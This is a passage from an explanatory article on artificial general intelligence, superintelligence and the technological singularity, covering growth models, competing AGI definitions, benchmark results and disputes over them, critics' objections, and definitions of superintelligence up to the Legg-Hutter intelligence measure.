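# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the technological singularity: three beliefs about accelerating AI

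## Three claims and the assumption they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and the technological singularity are separate predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), though they are often mentioned together. Believers in AGI expect machines to perform about as well as a person across most mental work. Believers in superintelligence expect machines to far exceed people in virtually every field. Believers in the singularity expect technological progress to become so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction or recognition.

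AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts both on one continuous scale. It defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), as the report defines it, is much further up the scale. It beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. It must also be general, so AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, does not count.

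The singularity, unlike AGI or superintelligence, is a process or event in history. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, describes it as a hypothetical future time when progress becomes extremely fast "because of AI or other technologies". A good enough set of tests could show that a machine had reached AGI, at least by somebody's definition. To tell whether a singularity was under way, one would have to look at the pace of change in science, the economy and daily life, because no test of a machine could show it.

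### Where the grouping comes from

The name "exponential view" appears in Michael Edmondson's *Spectrum of AI Views*, a short guide from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The guide lists six attitudes to AI: skeptical, cautious, adaptive, optimistic, exponential and apocalyptic. The exponential view holds that faster AI progress will bring large gains in productivity and prosperity, and that bold experiments are preferable to precautionary pauses. Edmondson's source for this view is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who describes what he calls techno-capital as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

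Other people use the same words differently. *Exponential View* is also the title of a newsletter by the writer Azeem Azhar, whose subject, according to McKinsey's *Author Talks*, is the widening gap between technology and society's ability to deal with it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used "exponential" as a name for the trend when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that "the exponential of the underlying technology" had gone about as expected.

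Below, "exponential view" has a broader meaning than Edmondson gives it. It covers any view that AI progress will compound fast enough to transform society within years or decades, whether the people who hold it dread or welcome the result. The label is loose, because some of these people expect growth faster than exponential, and it is possible to believe in AGI while expecting slow, steady progress towards it. But most arguments for any of the three claims rely on compounding at some point, so it helps to define compounding exactly.

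### Four ways to grow

A quantity compounds when its gains depend on its present size, as interest on savings does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes down one equation that covers several kinds of growth. Let A be whatever is growing:

rate of change of A = k × Aʳ

Here k sets the pace of growth and r sets how strongly growth depends on the size of A. If r is 0, A grows by the same amount every period, so growth is linear. If r is 1, the gain is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the percentage rate rises as A grows, and growth is hyperbolic.

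The equation for an S-curve, or logistic curve, is the exponential one minus a drag term, k × A² ÷ K, where K is a ceiling on A. The drag hardly matters while A is small, but it cancels the growth as A approaches K, and the curve flattens.

In the table, all four start at 1 and use round numbers for the constants. The S-curve has a ceiling of 200, and the constant in the hyperbolic formula puts its critical date at period 10.

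| Period (t) | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2ᵗ | S-curve: 200 ÷ (1 + 199 × 2⁻ᵗ) | Hyperbolic: 10 ÷ (10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 27.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 48.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 78.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 112.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 144.0 | 10.0 |
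| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 167.5 | infinite |

The exponential column doubles every period and would keep doubling forever. But a fixed doubling time doesn't have to be short, and something can grow exponentially for a long time without anyone much noticing. The *Microbial Primer* on the growth of epidemics gives the example of a single drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5% full, and a minute later it overflows.

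The exponential and the S-curve are nearly identical for the first few periods. At period 3 they differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in many real measurements. By period 10 the exponential is six times higher. It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from the early figures, because raising it from 200 to 400 delays the bend by only about one period. Ord points out that exponential growth usually runs into some limit, and that a longer record then shows it was the first part of an S-curve.

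This has already caused a dispute about AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. It fitted an exponential to the results, with the length doubling every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. The curve is steepest in June 2025 and flattens from there. Ge, Bastani and Bastani do not offer it as a forecast, and they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. The last model in their set came out in November 2025, so later models can test both fits.

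The hyperbolic column stays low for most of the table. It trails even the linear one until period 9, when both reach 10, and it overtakes the exponential only in about the last hundredth of the final period. It differs from the other curves in its doubling time. Going from 1 to 2 takes five periods, from 2 to 4 takes two and a half, and from 4 to 8 takes one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before period 10, so infinitely many doublings fit before then. Of the four curves, only this one reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the term from them.

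### A singularity that did not happen

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, found that a hyperbola was a good fit for 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. Crowding slows growth in most species, but they had guessed that people might be an exception. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The hyperbola reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November.

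The choice of day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and *Time* reported that he did not believe the population would become infinite. The equation was meant to draw attention to the problem of population growth. Still, the formula gives roughly 50 billion people for 2023, when the real figure was about 8 billion, and the predicted day has now passed without the prediction coming true.

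Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reexamined the record with newer data. Population followed a hyperbola from about 1700 to 2000, and that curve reaches infinity in 2030, very near the original date. After 2000 population departed from the curve, and Yakovenko now expects a peak at around 8.2 billion instead of a singularity. The hyperbola described population very well for three centuries, but the pattern did not hold for the next 25 years.

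Ord similarly thinks that hyperbolic models of AI progress might describe a real period of very fast growth, even though something will probably stop the process before it reaches infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If A grows at a rate of A × log A, for instance, it grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is enormous but finite at every date.

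A singularity in the historical sense therefore does not require one in the mathematical sense. Genewein and colleagues note that writers now commonly use the word for the outcome of any very rapid rise in AI, even if the equations describing that rise never reach infinity.

### Exponential in what?

The shape of a curve also depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is obviously more natural.

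The same difficulty affects AI as a whole. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) has been growing about tenfold a year. If ability rises in proportion to this input, it grows exponentially too. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability rises in a straight line. They think either is possible, or anything in between, and that growth could be faster than exponential if AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

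An exponential trend in computing power is therefore not enough to show that AGI is coming, let alone a singularity. Anyone arguing from the trend also has to explain how more computing power makes AI more capable, and how more capable AI would change the world.

### What will happen, what to call it, and whether it is good

A belief about AI can be about what will happen, what to call it, or whether it is good, though people tend to answer all three questions at once.

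The order of Edmondson's spectrum makes sense as a scale of how much change people expect, with the exponential and apocalyptic views side by side at the far end. It doesn't work as a scale of approval, because those two neighbours are the most hopeful and the most fearful positions. The exponential entry also includes policy advice against pauses. That advice does not follow from any growth rate, since someone could expect very fast progress and want to slow it down for that reason.

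In *VET*, Morris (2026) separates these strands with a framework that sorts statements about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how capable it is) and trajectory (how fast it is developing and spreading). The stories Morris calls "AI Hype" and "AI Doom" both present AI as powerful and moving quickly, but they differ on valence. Morris thinks both are exaggerated.

Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a 2025 guide to the industry's manifestos, similarly groups the utopians with the "doomers", since both believe in AI's unprecedented exponential power, and contrasts them with experts who regard AI as a normal technology like the personal computer or the internet. Two of the texts it excerpts both predict rapid progress but differ widely on its value. Andreessen's manifesto anticipates "an intelligence takeoff" and says that causing preventable deaths by slowing AI down is a form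 of murder. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, predicts that superhuman AI will have more impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and in one of its two endings humanity goes extinct.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that whether AGI will transform society is "analytically prior" to whether the transformation will be good. This seems logically right, since if AGI changes little, there is little to welcome or fear. They add that the first question gets less attention because arguments about extinction are more gripping, and that people's answers to it depend heavily on their views of history and technological change. If so, technical expertise in AI helps with the question but does not settle it.

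Two people could agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about which prediction has come true, because they define the terms differently. Suppose a machine matched human experts, but did not exceed them, across a broad set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it would fall short of their own definition of ASI and be well above their definition of AGI.

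"Singularity" is even more ambiguous. According to AISafety.info, people have used the term inconsistently, some stressing the rate of acceleration, others the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and others the impossibility of knowing what a much greater intelligence would do. Fisher and Severini, citing a 2013 survey by Anders Sandberg, count nine overlapping versions. An objection to one version, such as that nothing physical grows to infinity, may not apply to the others.

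## What believers in artificial general intelligence claim

"AGI" has several meanings, and the differences have mattered more since September 2026, when two leading figures in the AI industry said that AGI was here. Whether they are right depends heavily on the definition.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant machines that rival or surpass the human brain, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. The phrase didn't catch on. Around 2002 Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had not come across Gubrud's paper, suggested the same words to Ben Goertzel as the title for a book. The book, a collection Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007.

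The name set this group apart from a field that had lowered its ambitions. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI put AGI in its charter in 2018. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, described human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

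### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to jobs, but "most" could mean most tasks, most occupations or most wages. A highly capable program without a robot body might never qualify, because a lot of valuable work is physical. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use a similar definition but accept performance "at or above human level", which is a lower bar than outperforming people.

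According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a much more precise test, which was whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. But profit is a poor measure of generality, because a company could earn that much from a narrow product, and a fully general machine would fail the test if its makers gave it away.

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate performance and generality separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, but people could ask them about almost anything. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the performance levels as follows, and each can apply to a narrow system or a general one:

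| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Level 2, read strictly, is much harder to reach than matching the median person, because it compares AI with skilled adults. Most people can't translate Finnish at all, for example, but level 2 requires matching the median translator. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless equate their own median-person AGI with level 2.

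Morris and colleagues also hold that only a system's capabilities count, not how it works inside. The system has to show that it can do the tasks but does not have to be deployed, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* explains. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT was rated level 1 in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a different account of the same framework, in which current systems were competent narrow AI and had not reached AGI at any level. A chatbot could be competent at a few tasks and only emerging across the rest, so its rating depends heavily on which of the two one reports.

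Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and adapt those tests for machines. Each of ten abilities makes up 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. The score excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

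| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
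| Total | 27% | 57% |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability equal weight. A system that stored nothing new between sessions could still score 90% by doing perfectly on the other nine abilities, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. The objection doesn't affect the definition itself, since 90% is still a fail, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of distance and read 57% as a little over halfway to AGI. Google DeepMind also draws on human psychology in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), its follow-up to the levels, which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

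Unlike the other three, the remaining definition is about learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Someone who has memorised every chess opening may play chess well but learn an unfamiliar game slowly. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's idea, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can learn everything people can learn, and just as efficiently.

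ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, an AI beats it by matching human efficiency in actions, averaged over private games the AI has never seen.

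A definition of AGI tied to ARC puzzles avoids rewarding memorised knowledge, but it risks being too narrow, since it may measure aptitude for only one kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, finds that performance-based definitions risk being so loose that existing systems trivially pass.

### The case for expecting AGI

The best evidence for the belief is that AI systems have gained new abilities as well as improving at those they already had. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, and GPT-5 scored zero on only one. These are successive general-purpose models from one company, so the gains in sight, hearing and reasoning did not come from combining a separate program for each.

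Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, thinks language explains this. Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, and models trained on it could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig argued on these grounds that AGI had already arrived. By their standard, a system can be general without being especially good at any task.

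Performance on unfamiliar tasks has also risen, lately very fast. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September, both in ARC Prize's standard set-up.

It is less clear how much of this is due to scale. Newer models use more computing power but also better training methods, and test scores don't separate the two effects. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws, the formulas that relate computing power to performance, have predicted improvement very well over a limited range, though the curves eventually level off.

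Believers see no reason why AI should level off at the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says in Musser's article. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together, because machines have advantages that grow with computing power. They can think faster, hold more in working memory and make exact copies of themselves, including everything they have learned. Diminishing returns could still stop progress somewhere, but it would be a coincidence if that happened at the human level.

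In mathematics, at least, learning mostly from things people have written no longer seems to limit today's models to roughly human ability, though this was a reasonable worry a few years ago. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that proved a result about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and so a model can learn from its own attempts. In areas without quick and reliable checking, the argument for going beyond that level relies more on the lack of any known barrier, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration.

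### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which quotes both, points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold.

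The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, assessed Astra against the many tests that people had proposed. These range from Alan Turing's Imitation Game to tests in which a robot makes coffee or attends university, and the society says that none is generally accepted. Its evidence for Astra is strong in places but patchy overall. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Imitation Game, the society had to use results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities.

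The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the two statements, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra is an AGI.

Astra's most famous result is on ARC-AGI-3, where it has two scores. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write between moves. It scored 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, which lets OpenAI's own software preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories. The second run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

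The software affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had taken the test in the standard set-up.

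OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score is fair. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that agents do best when they remember what they have done. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol finished all six once it could retain its reasoning. Allowing this seems reasonable, since a person playing the game doesn't forget their train of thought after each move. ARC Prize replies that the standard set-up provides all the information a player needs, and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. It now reports both scores. The adapter run is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, while the standard run is better for comparing companies.

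With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games. But Astra's best run cost as much as nearly 1,500 human attempts, based on the roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, that ARC Prize paid its testers.

Even so, ARC Prize says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. When ARC Prize launched the test, it also said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

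### One model, four verdicts

Later models score higher, but a gap between the set-ups remains. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a good model to test the definitions on because it is strong in many areas. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second overall, behind Fable 5.2. It ranks first in scientific research workflows and in an early test of planning for robots, and second in factual knowledge.

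| Definition | What would count as success | How GPT-6.2 Astra does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Probably fails |
| Levels of AGI | General ability at level 2 or above | Passes level 1; level 2 is in dispute |
| A Definition of AGI | 100% across ten abilities | Probably fails on long-term memory |
| ARC Prize | Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Passes ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, falls short without it |

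The charter verdict rests mainly on *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch AI is one small organisation with unusual work, and a model could do better elsewhere. But "most economically valuable work" is a very broad claim, which should be hard to sustain if the best models fall short at a desk job in research. OpenAI has not helped to settle the question, as it gave no result for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically useful tasks (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026).

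Someone could argue from the Artificial Analysis results that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached at least the competent level across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues don't think current models are there yet, describing them as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Their report is recent enough to cite the Navier–Stokes proof.

Judging whether GPT-6.2 Astra meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition takes more inference. To earn the points for long-term storage, a model has to learn new facts, stories and preferences and still remember them later. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter helps a model keep track of one game, which is a much narrower ability. Unless GPT-6.2 Astra can also retain what it learns from experience, it cannot score above 90%, even with full marks on the other nine abilities.

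### Is the term too vague to mean anything?

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender would see such a table as evidence that AGI is "a vague signifier" for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance. They say the definitions mostly suit the companies' finances or the beliefs of a fringe movement. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is trying to build AGI, has admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Hanna and Bender think the term is mainly used to inspire awe, as "AI" was before marketers overused it, and to help executives avoid accountability while they collect public and private money.

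Huang and Brockman made a historic announcement without saying what would have made it false. Musser adds that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median dates for two targets that both sound like AGI are 69 years apart.

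The term AGI is still meaningful even though it has several definitions. Each of the four definitions rules something out, and three of them led to a fairly clear verdict on a real model. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is specific enough for anyone to apply by hand. Sarma and colleagues also found that a good deal of disagreement remains once people agree on a definition. Even colleagues in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so they must be disagreeing about something other than what the term means.

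The objection works well against anyone who says "AGI" without defining it, but not against someone who says that a machine will outperform people at most paid work, or match an educated adult on ten kinds of mental ability. Those claims have a definite meaning, though they may be false and Hanna and Bender clearly doubt them.

### Do present systems lack something essential?

Other critics accept that AGI is a meaningful concept but argue that current methods will not achieve it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems trained to predict words lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues instead that reliable AI needs built-in structure for combining ideas according to rules, in addition to what it learns from data.

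Under Morris and colleagues' principle that only capabilities count, an argument about architecture has to be a testable prediction that systems of a certain kind will keep failing at certain tasks. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites Marcus in support, made such a prediction in March, stating that the persistent difficulty large neural networks had with ARC tasks was "precisely what the present analysis predicts".

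The difficulty did not last. The winning score in the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration and planning as well as reasoning, rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in four months, though the change of set-up accounts for part of that rise. On this evidence, the strong version of the objection, that current kinds of neural network cannot do abstract reasoning or planning in unfamiliar settings, is wrong.

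A weaker version may survive because of how the models succeed. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. When it could also run code, it wrote map readers, search algorithms and planners for each game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 for agents that use a freely available language model to write and test small programs. Marcus could fairly say that this is the rule-based structure he had been asking for.

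Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, offer some evidence for mixing the two approaches. Their program contains no neural network and scored 13.33% on a public version of ARC-AGI-2, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone.

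The main question is whether people have to build the structure in, as Marcus thinks. Astra seems to have come up with its notation by itself, and it got its 99.9% without being able to run code. This suggests that a large enough network can learn to create the structure it needs, so the results count against Marcus's remedy even if they partly support his diagnosis. They are weaker evidence on whether scale alone is enough. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Astra contains some or is mostly a bigger version of earlier systems.

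LeCun's point about memory has held up better. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from how much of its own reasoning it can carry forward. Frieder's agents use a similar workaround, keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, but nothing they learn during a game changes the underlying model. With these files, the system scored an impressive 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card. Perhaps notes in a file are all the memory an AGI needs, since people rely on notebooks too. But people also get better at their jobs over months without writing everything down, and neither set-up tests for that.

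Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of data AI systems need. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet. It would read far less than a person and still learn and reason better. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because it counts actions only from the first contact with a new game and ignores everything that went into the training. Bach's standard is very demanding, though. By most definitions of AGI, a machine that matched a person would qualify even if it had needed a thousand lifetimes of reading.

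There is little evidence either way about AI's abilities in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra leads a test of planning for robots, but a language model can do that and still be far from running a kitchen. Goertzel also says that Astra lacks a creative spark and has so far done nothing for him that he couldn't have done himself, only more slowly. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a related test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones.

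Marcus has said what would change his mind. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, of which a single system would have to complete at least eight. He cited these criteria in his reply to Huang.

### Past the human level

Someone can believe in AGI without holding any view about what comes afterwards. Some of the definitions can't be used to measure later progress, because Hendrycks and colleagues' score stops at 100% and a model that has beaten ARC-AGI-3 can't improve on that result. Morris and colleagues do include a superhuman level, level 5, but reaching level 2 doesn't guarantee that anything will reach it.

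People often conflate AGI with superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas complains that many who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Part of the reason may be that AI has developed unevenly. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, and their weakest abilities will be the last to reach the human level. There may therefore never be a machine that only matches people at every task.

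Even so, a system could for a long time be far better at mathematics than any mathematician but no better than an average office worker at keeping a project on track. Whether it would later outperform whole organisations of experts depends on how much its weakest abilities can improve, and at what cost.

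## What believers in superintelligence claim

The idea of a machine far cleverer than any person is older than the term "AGI". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity too, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good also thought that nobody could build one without learning more about the human brain or human thought, and he proposed a theory of how brain cells hold memory and meaning. Today's models result much more from large amounts of text and computing power than from any such theory.

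Most writers now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applies the word to any kind of mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Genetically enhanced people could qualify, although almost everyone now uses the word for AI.

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed.** The system can do only what a human mind can do, but far faster. A simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could fit four years' work on a doctoral thesis into an afternoon.
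- **Collective.** Many smaller minds together far outperform any existing organisation, as the world's scientists might if there were a thousand times more of them and they cooperated much better.
- **Quality.** The system is at least as fast as a person and also thinks better, as people think better than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees could not produce a proof in algebra even with unlimited time and numbers.

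The evidence for some of these is much better than for others. Engineers already know how to make programs run faster and how to run more of them. Predictions of quality superintelligence are the most speculative, because nobody has seen a mind that surpasses a human's as far as a human's surpasses a chimpanzee's.

### A strict meaning and a loose one

Good's machine only has to outperform any single person, but ASI as Google DeepMind defines it has to outperform a ten-year effort by tens of thousands of experts, about as many people as work in a whole research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues chose such a demanding standard partly because one AI system can run as millions of copies at once, which makes it unclear whether to compare it with one person or a large group.

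The experts in this comparison can use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a system whose performance barely changes when a large group of people is added to it. They decided against this definition because people with good AI tools might have something to add for a long time, which could make it much harder to meet. It also suggests that people would be obsolete, but somebody would still have to decide which results were worth having.

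Neither version is a practical test, because nobody will hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to compare them with a machine. Genewein and colleagues admit that people might not recognise an ASI, especially if they gave it only mundane tasks. They suggest substitute tests, such as contests between AI systems (as used to rate chess engines) and problems that one AI sets for another. But there is still no good measure of general ability above the human level.

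Companies and politicians use "superintelligence" much more loosely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion in early 2025 although it had no product. Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that the US government would start calling AI "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. By the autumn Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were also replacing "AI" with "super" wording on calls with investors, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Applying the word to existing chatbots has no bearing on Bostrom's claim or on DeepMind's.

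### A measure that does not stop at the human level

Comparing machines with experts is awkward for another reason, which is that experts get better as their tools improve. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both co-authors of the DeepMind report, proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't mention people at all. They defined intelligence as average performance across every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

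Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is a world with its own rules and rewards, such as a maze or a game against a particular opponent. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

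Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 10 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that was perfect in the simpler environment and useless in the other would score about 0.00098. An agent that was perfect in the complex environment but earned only 90% of the reward in the simpler one would score lower, about 0.00088. The real sum is over infinitely many environments, so an agent needs very broad ability to score well.

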